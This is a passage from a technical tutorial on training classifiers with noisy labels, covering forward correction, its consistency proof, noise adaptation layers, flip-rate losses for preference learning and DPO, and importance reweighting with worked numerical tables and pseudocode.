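| 0.95 | (0.86, 0.14) | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | (0.97, 0.03) | 0.02 | 0.99 |

In ordinary training, a label has the most effect when the model's prediction is furthest from it. Under forward correction, a label has the most effect when the prediction is near an even split, and almost none when the model is confident. This helps when the model is confident that a photograph shows a cat and the label "dog" is wrong. But if the animal is a dog, the correct label has just as little effect, and training on other, similar photographs has to correct the error.

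How much forward correction softens a label depends on that label's column of $T$. In the example, nobody labels a cat or a dog as a truck, so the reverse posterior for a truck label is always (0, 0, 1), and the gradient is the same as without correction.

The recorded labels keep training from being circular, even though the targets are computed from the model's own predictions. Suppose the model predicts exactly the clean posterior (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). Annotators record cat, dog and truck for such photographs with probabilities 0.575, 0.38 and 0.045, and the soft label gives cat 0.97, 0.63 and 0 in the three cases. The average is 0.80, which matches the prediction, so the updates cancel on average. If the model had predicted something else, the labels would have occurred at different rates from those its prediction implies, and the average update would not have been zero.

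Feng and colleagues give the same derivation for matrices that vary with the input. They call the softening an illusion, because a model trained long enough on a fixed dataset fits the wrong labels anyway.

### Why the minimiser is the clean posterior

Patrini and colleagues proved that forward correction is classifier-consistent. For cross-entropy, the argument is short and starts with a single input whose clean posterior is $\eta$.

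1. Its noisy labels follow the distribution $\tilde\eta = T^\top \eta$.
2. The expected forward loss is therefore $-\sum_j \tilde\eta_j \log q_j$, where $q = T^\top p$.
3. An expected cross-entropy is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, here when $q = \tilde\eta$. The model can achieve this, since $p = \eta$ does it.
4. So at the minimum $T^\top p = T^\top \eta$. If $T$ has an inverse, this leaves only $p = \eta$.
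5. The ordinary loss on clean labels is also smallest at $p = \eta$, so the two losses have the same minimiser.

The code never computes $T^{-1}$, which appears only in the proof. Training has to find the $p$ that fits the noisy labels after $T$ is applied to it, which amounts to solving the equations that backward correction solves with $T^{-1}$.

The expected forward loss on noisy labels and the expected ordinary loss on clean labels have the same minimiser but different values. In the example, the forward loss at the clean posterior is 0.83 and the ordinary loss is 0.61. Forward correction is therefore not risk-consistent, and the forward loss on held-out data does not estimate the clean loss.

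Step 3 holds for any *proper* loss, meaning one whose expected value is smallest when the prediction equals the true probabilities. Squared error is proper, but absolute error is not, because its expected value is smallest when the prediction puts all the probability on the most likely class. The theorem of Patrini and colleagues covers proper losses in general, provided that an invertible function such as the softmax maps the network's scores to probabilities.

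Step 4 fails when $T$ is singular. If annotators labelled both cats and dogs "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time, the noisy labels would determine the total probability of cat and dog but not how it divides between them. A nearly singular matrix satisfies the theorem but still magnifies errors. With 45% of each of two classes mislabelled, the noisy probability of cat is $0.45 + 0.1\eta$, where $\eta$ is the clean probability, so an error of 0.01 in fitting the noisy probability becomes an error of 0.10 in $\eta$. Avoiding the explicit inverse makes training more stable but does not recover the information lost to the noise.

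The proof also treats each input separately and lets $p$ take any value. A real network uses the same weights for all inputs, so the result applies only if the network can represent the clean posterior at every input.

The expectation in step 2 is over all the labels an input might have received, which requires unlimited data, but a real photograph usually has only one label. For a single photograph labelled dog, the forward loss is smallest at $p$ = (0, 1, 0), where it equals $-\log 0.9 = 0.11$, rather than at the clean posterior. A network flexible enough to satisfy the theorem may also be flexible enough to reach the corresponding minimum for every photograph in the training set.

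Because the argument never compares one input with another, it works equally well if each input has its own known, invertible matrix $T(x)$.

### From learned noise layers to a fixed matrix

The forward loss began as a change to the network's architecture. In *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels*, Sukhbaatar, Bruna and colleagues (2014) added a linear layer after the softmax. Its weights were the noise matrix, with the true classes in the columns. They learned these weights together with the rest of the network and, after each update, projected them back to a valid probability matrix. They removed the layer at test time.

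They saw that the loss alone cannot identify the matrix, so they kept the layer fixed at the identity at first, then let training update it, with weight decay pulling it away from the identity. They justified this by showing that, under what they call strong assumptions, the true matrix has the smallest trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) among the matrices that fit the noisy labels. The three explanations of the cat and dog labels in the previous section have traces of 1.6, 1.75 and 2, so choosing the smallest trace would pick the true one there too.

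On SVHN, a set of about 600,000 photographed house-number digits, an ordinary network handled up to 30% wrong labels, and one with a noise layer handled up to 70%. A layer fixed at the true matrix performed no better than the learned one, which is encouraging for learned layers. However, too much weight decay in the schedule produces a matrix with more noise than the labels contain, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues note that tuning the decay requires clean labels.

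They also included images that belong to none of the classes by giving the network an extra "outlier" class. If the outliers' labels are spread evenly over the real classes, and no image carries the label "outlier", the enlarged matrix is singular, because predicting "outlier" with certainty gives the same label probabilities as splitting the prediction evenly among the real classes. Adding some outlier images with the correct label "outlier" makes the matrix invertible. This is an alternative to filtering outliers out, and the added images are often easy to find because almost any unrelated pictures will do.

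In *Training Deep Neural-Networks Using a Noise Adaptation Layer* (2017), Goldberger and Ben-Reuven use a second softmax for the noise layer, so its outputs are valid probabilities without projection. They treat the clean label as a hidden variable and maximise the same likelihood as the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. EM alternates between computing the reverse posterior for every example and refitting the network and the noise rates to these soft labels. This is the same soft relabelling that occurs in the gradient, but done in separate rounds. One version of their layer also uses the input's features, to cover instance-dependent noise. According to *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024), Goldberger and Ben-Reuven first train the network without the layer and then train both together, starting the layer from the network's confusion matrix (its table of predicted against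 recorded labels).

The matrix is simpler to get when an automatic process produced the noisy labels. *Training a Neural Network in a Low-Resource Setting* (2018) combines a small clean dataset with a large automatically labelled one. It assumes that the same process can also label the clean examples, so that each has both a clean and a noisy label.

Patrini and colleagues considered the schedules and penalties for learning the layer problematic, so they made it a constant. They first estimated $T$, then trained the network with the forward loss. With $T$ fixed, training can no longer account for the noise by changing the matrix, but it also cannot correct a bad estimate. The minimum-volume method described in the previous section returned to joint learning, with a firmer theory of which matrix to prefer.

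### The 2017 experiments with a known matrix

To test the corrected losses separately from the estimation of $T$, Patrini and colleagues added noise to clean datasets and used the exact matrix in the losses. For asymmetric noise in CIFAR-10, they relabeled a fraction $N$ of trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses, cats as dogs, and dogs as cats. In CIFAR-100, whose classes form 20 groups of five, they gave a fraction $N$ of each class the label of the next class in its group. They trained residual networks, a standard design for images, with 14 layers for CIFAR-10 and 44 for CIFAR-100. The table shows accuracy in percent on clean test images.

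| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 87.8 | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 20% | 83.7 | 81.5 | 85.6 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric, 20% | 85.0 | 83.8 | 86.3 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric, 60% | 57.6 | 75.2 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100, none | 68.5 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 20% | 57.9 | 55.1 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric, 20% | 63.5 | 53.8 | 68.1 |
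| CIFAR-100, asymmetric, 60% | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 |

At 60% asymmetric noise, forward correction gains 27 points on CIFAR-10 and 51 on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-100 it practically removes the effect of the noise. These are the most striking numbers in the paper, but the setting is extreme. When 60% of cats carry the label dog, dog is the most common label even for the clearest photograph of a cat. A classifier that learned the noisy labels perfectly would get all five affected classes of CIFAR-10 wrong, for an accuracy of about 50%, and nearly every image in CIFAR-100. The uncorrected networks did only somewhat better than that. The exact matrix supplies the missing fact, that most cats are labelled dog. (With an estimated matrix, the gains at this noise level were smaller, and on CIFAR-100 there was none.)

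The rows with 20% noise are closer to the noise one would expect in real labels. In those rows, forward correction gains one to two points on CIFAR-10 and five to six on CIFAR-100.

Each result in the table comes from a single run, but the noise-free results give a rough idea of how much chance affects them. Without noise, $T$ is the identity and all three losses are the same function, so any difference between their results comes from chance. On CIFAR-10, the difference is 0.2 points with a 14-layer network, but with 32 layers the three runs gave 90.1%, 90.1% and 91.2%. A gain of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 could therefore be due to chance, while the gains on CIFAR-100 are much larger than these differences.

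Patrini and colleagues repeated the smaller experiments five times. On MNIST, with 60% of the images in five digit classes mislabelled, cross-entropy reached 53.0% accuracy, backward correction 93.0% and forward correction 97.3%, compared with 97.9% without noise. On film reviews classified as positive or negative, forward correction had no consistent advantage over backward correction. With 40% of one class and 5% of the other mislabelled, backward correction was slightly more accurate with one network (82.1% to 80.9%) and forward correction with another (84.7% to 83.6%).

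The gain was much smaller on real noise. On Clothing1M, with the matrix from its 50,000 curated images, accuracy was 68.9% with cross-entropy, 69.1% with backward correction and 69.8% with forward correction. The test of Chen and colleagues showed that errors in this dataset depend heavily on the image, so one matrix can remove only part of the damage. Training the forward-corrected network further on the 50,000 clean images raised its accuracy to 80.4%, compared with 75.2% for a network trained on those images alone. Patrini and colleagues did not give the uncorrected network the same further training, so it is unclear how much of this improvement is due to the correction.

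### Raters who sometimes answer at random

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), one of the founding papers on learning from human preferences, uses the same loss without naming it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without a programmed score. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A network called a reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent then learned to behave in ways that the reward model rated highly.

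This is a classification problem with two classes, "first clip better" and "second clip better". The reward model gives each clip a total reward, and the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns the difference $\Delta$ between them into a probability, $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. This formula already accounts for mistakes between clips of nearly equal quality, because $\sigma(\Delta)$ is then close to one half. But it predicts almost no mistakes when the clips are very unequal. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people make errors at some constant rate even when the difference is clear, so they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

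A random answer agrees with the rater's real preference half of the time, so this amounts to a 5% chance of a flipped label. If $\Delta$ is the predicted reward of the chosen clip minus that of the other, the probability of the recorded choice is

$$0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05 = 0.95\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05\,(1 - \sigma(\Delta)).$$

The right-hand side is forward correction with a matrix that has 0.95 on the diagonal and 0.05 elsewhere. The loss is $-\log(0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta))$, and it cannot exceed $-\log 0.05 = 3.00$. Its pull on the reward difference, the rate at which the loss falls as $\Delta$ grows, is

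$$(1 - \sigma)\,\frac{0.9\,\sigma}{0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma},$$

whereas the pull of the ordinary loss is $1 - \sigma$.

| Probability the model gave the rater's choice | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss | Ordinary pull | Corrected pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.97 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.83 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 2.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

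The corrected pull peaks at 0.63, when the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 19%, and declines as that probability falls further. If a rater presses the wrong key on an obvious pair, that comparison therefore hardly affects the reward model, whereas the ordinary loss would give it more influence than almost any other. As in the cats and dogs example, $T$ is used only during training, and the agent maximises the predicted reward itself.

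Christiano and colleagues report that their modifications, including this one, were helpful in early experiments. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that they do not say how they chose the 10% rate, and describes a variant that fits the rate to the data.

### Flip rates for single comparisons and for verifiers

A constant flip rate implies that raters are as likely to slip on two long, technical answers as on two short ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, drop this assumption for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each comparison gets its own flip rate $\varepsilon$, and the loss is

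$$-\log\big((1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the language model's implicit reward gives to the recorded choice. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is the loss of Christiano and colleagues. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the comparison has no influence, and above that it counts as evidence for the response that the rater rejected. A logistic regression predicts $\varepsilon$ from the lengths of the two responses, the language model's uncertainty about them and the gap between their implicit rewards. Training alternates between this regression and the language model.

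Xu and colleagues prove that the loss is consistent if the flip rates are correct. They also prove that the regression finds the correct rates, but that proof assumes the language model's preferences are already correct, so there is no guarantee when the loss and the regression are used together.

Xu and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the comparisons in two datasets and measured how often the trained model ranked unflipped test pairs correctly. With 40% of UltraFeedback flipped, Llama-3.1-8B reached 78.9% accuracy with their method, compared with 65.0% for plain DPO and 66.6% for the best alternative. However, the flips were unusually predictable, because they flipped the pairs that scored above a threshold in a logistic model using the same kind of features as their own regression. They restricted their regression to the length features to make its task harder, but human errors may follow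 such features much less closely. Without added flips, their method raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Pythia-1B, from 68.2% with plain DPO to 73.1%, but another language model judged its written answers to be no better.

rDPO, one of the alternatives tested, is backward correction for two classes with a constant flip rate. It adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the ordinary pull. With a 5% flip rate, a comparison to which the model gave a probability of 0.01 has a pull of 1.05 under rDPO, 0.99 without correction, and 0.15 under the forward loss. With 40% of the comparisons flipped, Pythia-1B scored 47.7% on UltraFeedback with rDPO and 51.9% with plain DPO. This is not a clean comparison of forward with backward correction, because rDPO assumes a constant flip rate and the flips depended on the pair.

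A verifier, a program that checks a language model's answers and rewards the correct ones, can also produce noisy labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3. The forward loss does not carry over directly because the language model is not predicting the verifier's verdict, so there are no predicted label probabilities to pass through $T$. Corrections instead adjust the reward or the policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the model to earn more reward.

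*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) analyses noisy rewards in group relative policy optimisation, which compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt. If the verifier accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of right ones, the noise multiplies the part of the expected gradient that comes from the rewards by $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. With rates of 10% and 20%, the factor is 0.7. For a given prompt, this changes the size of the step but not its direction. The method estimates the two rates and uses them to remove the bias, so it is related to backward correction. It improved results by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics tasks and 1.5 on programming tasks.

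Cai and colleagues derive both a backward correction of the reward and a correction they call forward, which reweights the terms of the policy gradient and needs only the rate at which the verifier rejects correct answers. In their tests, the forward version converged faster than the backward one and remained stable under heavier noise. Despite its name, this correction is a different calculation from the loss in this section, which applies one step earlier, when someone trains a reward model or a learned verifier on verdicts that are sometimes wrong.

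## Importance reweighting step by step

Importance reweighting keeps the ordinary loss but weights each example, and it uses the noise matrix only to compute these weights. An example gets a small weight if its label is probably wrong and a weight above 1 if its label is probably right. The extra weight makes up for similar examples that the annotators mislabeled.

### From a clean average to a weighted noisy one

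The method is a case of importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution from samples of another. Kimura and Hino describe multiplying each sampled value by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. A common use in machine learning is to correct for test inputs that differ from the training inputs. With noisy labels, only the labels change, so the ratio involves only label probabilities.

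Take a single input with clean posterior $\eta$ and noisy posterior $\tilde\eta$, and let $\ell_j$ be the model's ordinary loss under label $j$. Multiplying and dividing each term of the clean average by $\tilde\eta_j$ gives

$$\sum_j \eta_j\,\ell_j = \sum_j \tilde\eta_j\,\frac{\eta_j}{\tilde\eta_j}\,\ell_j.$$

The left-hand side is the average loss over clean labels. The right-hand side is an average over noisy labels, with each loss weighted by $w_j = \eta_j/\tilde\eta_j$. Averaging over all inputs turns the left-hand side into the clean expected risk. This holds for any classifier and any loss, so the method is risk-consistent when the weights are correct.

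For the photograph with clean posterior (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), and a model that predicts exactly these probabilities, the numbers are as follows.

| Recorded label | Clean probability | Noisy probability | Weight | Ordinary loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.80 | 0.575 | 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| dog | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 1.90 | 0.75 |
| truck | 0.05 | 0.045 | 1.11 | 3.00 | 3.33 |

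The average of the weighted losses under the noisy probabilities is 0.61, which is the expected loss on clean labels. The weights average 1, so the method does not change the overall size of the loss.

The weight is the probability that the recorded label is correct, divided by that label's diagonal entry in $T$. For the dog label, the probability is 0.36, the dog entry of the reverse posterior, and the weight is 0.36/0.9 = 0.39. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) describes the weight roughly as the probability alone. The division makes up for correct labels that the noise removed. Annotators label only 70% of clear cat photographs as cat, so each photograph in that 70% counts 1/0.7 = 1.43 times, and together they count as much as all the clear cat photographs would have if labeled correctly.

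### The weight for two classes

Noisy data can teach a model the noisy posterior directly, so Liu and Tao wrote the weight in terms of that. With the cat and dog rates, the noisy probability of cat is $q = 0.1 + 0.6\eta$. Solving for $\eta$ and dividing by $q$ gives the weight for a photograph labelled cat, $(q - 0.1)/(0.6\,q)$. In general,

$$w = \frac{q - \rho_{\text{other}}}{(1 - \rho_1 - \rho_2)\,q},$$

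where $q$ is the noisy probability of the recorded label, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the two flip rates, and $\rho_{\text{other}}$ is the rate at which the *other* class receives this label. For a photograph labelled dog, that is the 30% of cats labelled dog, so confusing the two rates is an easy mistake. The formula assumes that the flip rates sum to less than 1.

| Clean probability of cat | Noisy probability of cat | Weight if labelled cat | Weight if labelled dog |
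|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.38 | 0.48 |
| 0.95 | 0.67 | 1.42 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.43 | 0 |

A wrong label on a perfectly clear photograph gets a weight of zero. On an ambiguous photograph, both labels get a positive weight because either could be right.

Liu and Tao also give a version that uses inverse noise rates, such as the share of dog labels that belong to cats. It performed poorly in their tests, which they attributed to how they estimated those rates. A more basic problem is that the derivation treats the chance that a dog label belongs to a cat as the same for every photograph, which contradicts class-conditional noise. If cats and dogs are equally common, this version gives a dog label on an unmistakable cat a weight of 1.04, when the right weight is 0. Converting measured inverse rates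 to the noise matrix before computing the weights avoids this problem.

### The weight for many classes

With more than two classes, it is simpler to start from an estimate $p$ of the clean posterior. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* uses

$$w = \frac{p_{\tilde y}}{(T^\top p)_{\tilde y}}, \qquad \text{with the loss } -w \log p_{\tilde y}.$$

The numerator is the predicted probability of the recorded label, and the denominator is the probability of the same label after multiplying the prediction vector by $T^\top$. For the photograph labelled dog, these are 0.15 and 0.38, which gives the weight of 0.39 in the first table.

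The weight has an upper limit. The denominator is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of them is $T_{\tilde y\tilde y}\,p_{\tilde y}$, so

$$w \le \frac{p_{\tilde y}}{T_{\tilde y\tilde y}\,p_{\tilde y}} = \frac{1}{T_{\tilde y\tilde y}}.$$

In the example, a cat label can weigh at most 1.43, and a dog or truck label at most 1.11. With ten classes and 80% symmetric noise, the limit is 5. With $K$ classes, if each diagonal entry is the largest in its row, it is at least $1/K$, so no weight exceeds $K$. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* concludes that the method is stable without the truncation of large weights that many other uses of importance weighting require.

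Backward correction behaves much worse than importance reweighting under heavy noise. With 45% of each of two classes mislabelled, backward correction multiplies losses by 5.5 and −4.5, while importance weights are never negative and are at most 1/0.55 = 1.82. The information lost to noise still affects reweighting, because it makes the weights sensitive to errors in the estimated posterior. At this noise level, raising the estimated probability of the noisy label from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the weight from 1.00 to 1.18.

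Training also needs more data when the weights are large. When the noisy posterior is known, Liu and Tao's error bound contains the largest weight as a factor. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* claims that reweighting needs no larger sample than ordinary training, but its proof drops a factor of $K$ between two lines, so the claim does not follow.

### Taking the posterior from a separate model

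Computing the weights requires the clean posterior, which the classifier is supposed to learn. One solution is to train a reference model first, compute all the weights from it, and then train the final classifier with those weights fixed.

Liu and Tao did this with classical methods. They considered three ways to estimate the noisy posterior:

- A probabilistic classifier such as logistic regression is the easiest, but its formula may not fit the true probabilities however much data there is.
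- Kernel density estimation applies Bayes' rule to separate estimates of how densely all inputs, and the inputs with each label, fill the space. It converges to the right answer but needs a great many examples when the inputs have more than a few dimensions.
- Density-ratio estimation skips the two densities and fits their ratio directly. This was their choice, using a procedure called KLIEP, which looks for the ratio that best turns the distribution of all inputs into the distribution of inputs with a given label.

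They proved that the resulting classifier is consistent if the family of candidate ratios contains the true one. Convergence may be slow, since their error bound can shrink as slowly as the inverse fourth root of the number of examples with the rarer label. Halving the bound would then take sixteen times as much data, compared with four times at the usual square-root rate.

For a neural network, the natural reference model is one trained with forward correction, because its softmax output already estimates the clean posterior. A model trained with the ordinary loss estimates the noisy posterior $\tilde\eta$ instead, so with many classes one has to solve $T^\top p = \tilde\eta$ for the clean posterior $p$. Neither model should compute weights for the examples it was trained on. A model that has memorised a wrong dog label predicts dog with certainty and gives that label the maximum weight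 of 1.11. To avoid this, one can split the data into parts and weight each part with a model trained on the others.

Fixed, non-negative weights keep a convex loss convex, so it still has no local minima that could trap the optimiser. They also work with any software that accepts a weight for each example. In the Python library biquality-learn, the user supplies *bqlearn.irlnl.IRLNL* with one model that estimates the noisy posterior and a second that trains on the weighted examples.

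That library handles many classes by comparing each class with all the others combined. For dog, biquality-learn's *Noise Transition Matrices* combines cats and trucks into a single class "not dog" and averages the rates at which they are labelled dog. If the three classes are equally common, the average of 30% for cats and 10% for trucks is 20%. A clear cat labelled dog then gets a weight of (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.48 instead of 0. The shortcut is exact only if all other classes receive the label at the same rate, as under symmetric noise. With asymmetric noise, computing the weights from the full matrix is better.

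Someone who already has a good reference model often does not need a second model. Reweighting is useful when the final classifier must be smaller than the reference model, use a loss that does not produce probabilities, or be compared with other classifiers on noisy held-out data.

### Taking the posterior from the model being trained

The alternative is to compute the weights from the current predictions of the network itself, batch by batch. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* does this, and it is the usual form of the method for neural networks:

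```
T = noise_matrix                    # K x K, rows = true classes, not trainable

for x, noisy_label in training_batches:
    log_p = log_softmax(network(x))
    p = exp(log_p)                  # or the output of a separate model
    q = p @ T
    w = p[noisy_label] / q[noisy_label]
    w = stop_gradient(w)            # "detach" in PyTorch
    loss = mean(w * -log_p[noisy_label])
    update the network's weights to reduce loss

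prediction = argmax(network(new_x))     # no T here
```

Bae, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Dirichlet-based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning*, point out the weakness: while the classifier is imperfect, so are the weights, and the weighted loss no longer matches the clean one. (They attribute this version to Liu and Tao as well, whose experiments in fact used density ratios.)

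When the network is confidently wrong, importance reweighting gives little weight to the labels that could correct it. Suppose the network is 99% sure that a photograph of a dog shows a cat. The correct label "dog" then gets a weight of 0.01/0.306 = 0.03 instead of the correct 1.11. A wrong label "cat" would get 1.43 instead of 0.

It can still recover, because correct labels are more common. When the code holds the weights constant during backpropagation, the average gradient of the weighted cross-entropy on the logit of class $k$, over the noisy labels of one input, is

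$$p_k\left(\sum_j \frac{\tilde\eta_j\,p_j}{q_j} - \frac{\tilde\eta_k}{q_k}\right), \qquad q = T^\top p.$$

This is zero for every class only if the ratio $\tilde\eta_k/q_k$ is the same for all of them. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the ratio must be 1 and $q = \tilde\eta$. If $T$ is invertible, then $p = \eta$. The updates therefore stop at the clean posterior, but they can take a long time to reach it. For the misjudged dog, the average push towards dog is 0.03, compared with 0.99 under the right weights.

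### Why the gradient must not flow through the weight

The line with `stop_gradient` is important because automatic differentiation follows every operation that involves the network's output, including the calculation of the weight. Without that line, training can reduce the loss by changing the weight instead of fitting the label.

The full expression for one example is

$$-\frac{p_{\tilde y}\log p_{\tilde y}}{(T^\top p)_{\tilde y}}.$$

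As $p_{\tilde y}$ approaches zero, $p_{\tilde y}\log p_{\tilde y}$ also approaches zero. If the model gives the remaining probability to a class that annotators sometimes record as $\tilde y$, the denominator stays above zero, so the loss approaches zero too. The next table shows this for a photograph labelled dog when the remaining probability goes to cat.

| Probability of dog | Ordinary loss | Weight | Weighted loss |
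|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.07 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.003 | 0.02 |

The weighted loss peaks at a dog probability of about 0.23. Above that, training raises the probability of dog. Below it, a gradient that includes the weight *lowers* the probability of dog, so the label "dog" counts as evidence for cat. This happens to the photograph with predictions (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), whose dog probability is below the peak. With the weight held constant, the gradient on its dog logit is −0.34, so training raises the logit. When the gradient flows through the weight, it is +0.15, so training lowers the logit.

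In the problem with only cats and dogs, a network that calls every animal a cat with certainty has zero loss on every example, whatever the label. The true clean posterior has a higher loss if any photograph is ambiguous. This does not contradict risk consistency, which assumes that the weights are correct and stay the same for every classifier.

The formula in *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* does not specify whether the gradient passes through the weight, so anyone reimplementing the method has to decide.

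Stopping the gradient protects training but not model selection. If each candidate network computes its own weights on held-out data, the one that always predicts cat still has a loss of zero. Comparing models by weighted loss requires one fixed set of weights from a separate reference model. Another option is to measure how often the model predicts the recorded label on held-out noisy data. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* uses this measure to decide when to stop training.

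### Negative weights, small denominators and warm-up

Estimated weights can be negative, although exact weights never are. In the two-class problem, the noisy probability of dog cannot fall below 0.3. If the reference model estimates it as 0.25, the weight is (0.25 − 0.3)/(0.6 × 0.25) = −0.33. Training would then push the probability of dog towards zero without limit, as in backward correction. At an estimate of 0.02, the weight would be −23.

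The remedy is to replace negative weights with zero. *Deep Learning Classification With Noisy Labels* (2020) describes the same safeguard in a related method that weights examples by a relevance score. The right weight lies between 0 and $1/T_{\tilde y\tilde y}$, so clipping an individual weight to this range can only bring it closer to the right one. Clipping also introduces a small bias. When a clear photograph has a wrong label, the right weight is zero. Clipping removes the errors below zero and leaves those above, so these labels keep some influence on average. Weights of the form $p_{\tilde y}/(T^\top p)_{\tilde y}$ need no clipping, because every number in them is non-negative.

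Computing the weights can still involve dividing by almost zero. The log printed in biquality-learn's *Importance Reweighthing Efficiency Against Different Noise Models* contains a divide-by-zero warning from the reweighting code. Liu and Tao set the weight to zero when the noisy probability of the recorded label is zero. Another common fix is to add a small constant to the denominator, but this can make the weight too small for a label that examples of other classes never receive. In the example, nobody mislabels a cat or dog as a truck, so a truck label should always have a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11. If the model gives truck a probability of $10^{-9}$ and the constant is $10^{-8}$, the weight falls to 0.09, and a label that is certainly correct loses most of its influence when the model is most wrong. Computing the weight as the exponential of $\log p_{\tilde y} - \log q_{\tilde y}$, with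 both logarithms taken directly from the logits, avoids this.

A milder adjustment moves all the weights towards 1. Kimura and Hino describe two versions for importance weighting in general, and both accept some bias in return for stability. The first raises each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights 1.39 and 0.39 become 1.18 and 0.63. The second replaces the denominator with a mixture of the two probabilities:

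$$\frac{\eta_j}{(1-\lambda)\,\tilde\eta_j + \lambda\,\eta_j}.$$

For noisy labels, this is the same as replacing $T$ with $(1-\lambda)T + \lambda I$, because multiplying $\eta$ by the transpose of that matrix gives the same mixture. Patrini and colleagues suggested this mixture for backward correction, and biquality-learn offers it for reweighting as an option, off by default. Since the weights have an upper limit anyway, mixing makes most sense when the noise is heavy or the posterior is unreliable.

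A network that computes its own weights also needs a warm-up of a few epochs (passes through the training data) with another loss. Before training, it gives all three classes about the same probability, so the weights are 1.25 for every cat label, 0.77 for every dog label and 1.11 for every truck label. These weights correct the overall frequency of the labels but contain no information about individual photographs.

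The warm-up loss affects the first weights. After a warm-up with ordinary cross-entropy, the network's predictions are close to the noisy posterior. For the photograph labelled dog, the weight is then 0.38/0.519 = 0.73 instead of 0.39, so reweighting at first corrects too little. After a warm-up with forward correction, the predictions are closer to the clean posterior and the weights are closer to their final values. Forward correction requires no extra information, since it uses the same matrix as reweighting.

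### What the guarantee assumes

Liu and Tao proved that any loss designed for clean labels can be used with reweighting. This includes absolute error, which the theorem for forward correction excludes because it is not a proper loss, the hinge loss of support vector machines, which does not produce probabilities, and losses that penalise some mistakes more than others. Reweighting reproduces how the loss would behave on clean data, including any flaws. However, a network that computes its own weights has to output probabilities, so the wider choice of losses mostly benefits those who use a separate reference model.

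The theorem assumes accurate flip rates and an accurate noisy posterior. Liu and Tao say that their method depends crucially on the posterior estimate, and they name better estimation as the main task for future work. Forward correction does not need a posterior in advance because it learns one as it trains.

Reweighting also requires that annotators sometimes label each true class correctly. The derivation divides by $\tilde\eta_j$, which must be positive wherever $\eta_j$ is positive. A positive diagonal entry $T_{jj}$ guarantees this. The weights can only increase or decrease the influence of labels already in the data, so if images that clearly show a cat are never labeled "cat", there are no correctly labeled examples of them to weight more heavily.

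An extreme case is a pair of annotators' buttons wired the wrong way round, so that every cat is labelled dog and every dog is labelled cat:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

These labels contain all the information that clean labels would, and the matrix is its own inverse. Forward correction swaps the two predicted probabilities before computing the loss, so the network learns the true classes without difficulty. Under reweighting, a clear photograph of a cat has the label dog and a weight of 0/1 = 0. Every other clear photograph also has a weight of 0, so the network learns nothing from any of them.

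Slightly ambiguous photographs do not help much. If a photograph shows a cat with probability 0.99, 99% of such photographs have the label dog and a weight of 0.01, and the other 1% have the label cat and a weight of 99. The average is right, but a handful of examples determine it. A small diagonal entry causes a milder version of this problem. If annotators label only 5% of a class correctly, those examples get weights of up to 20 and have to represent the whole class.

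### Liu and Tao's experiments

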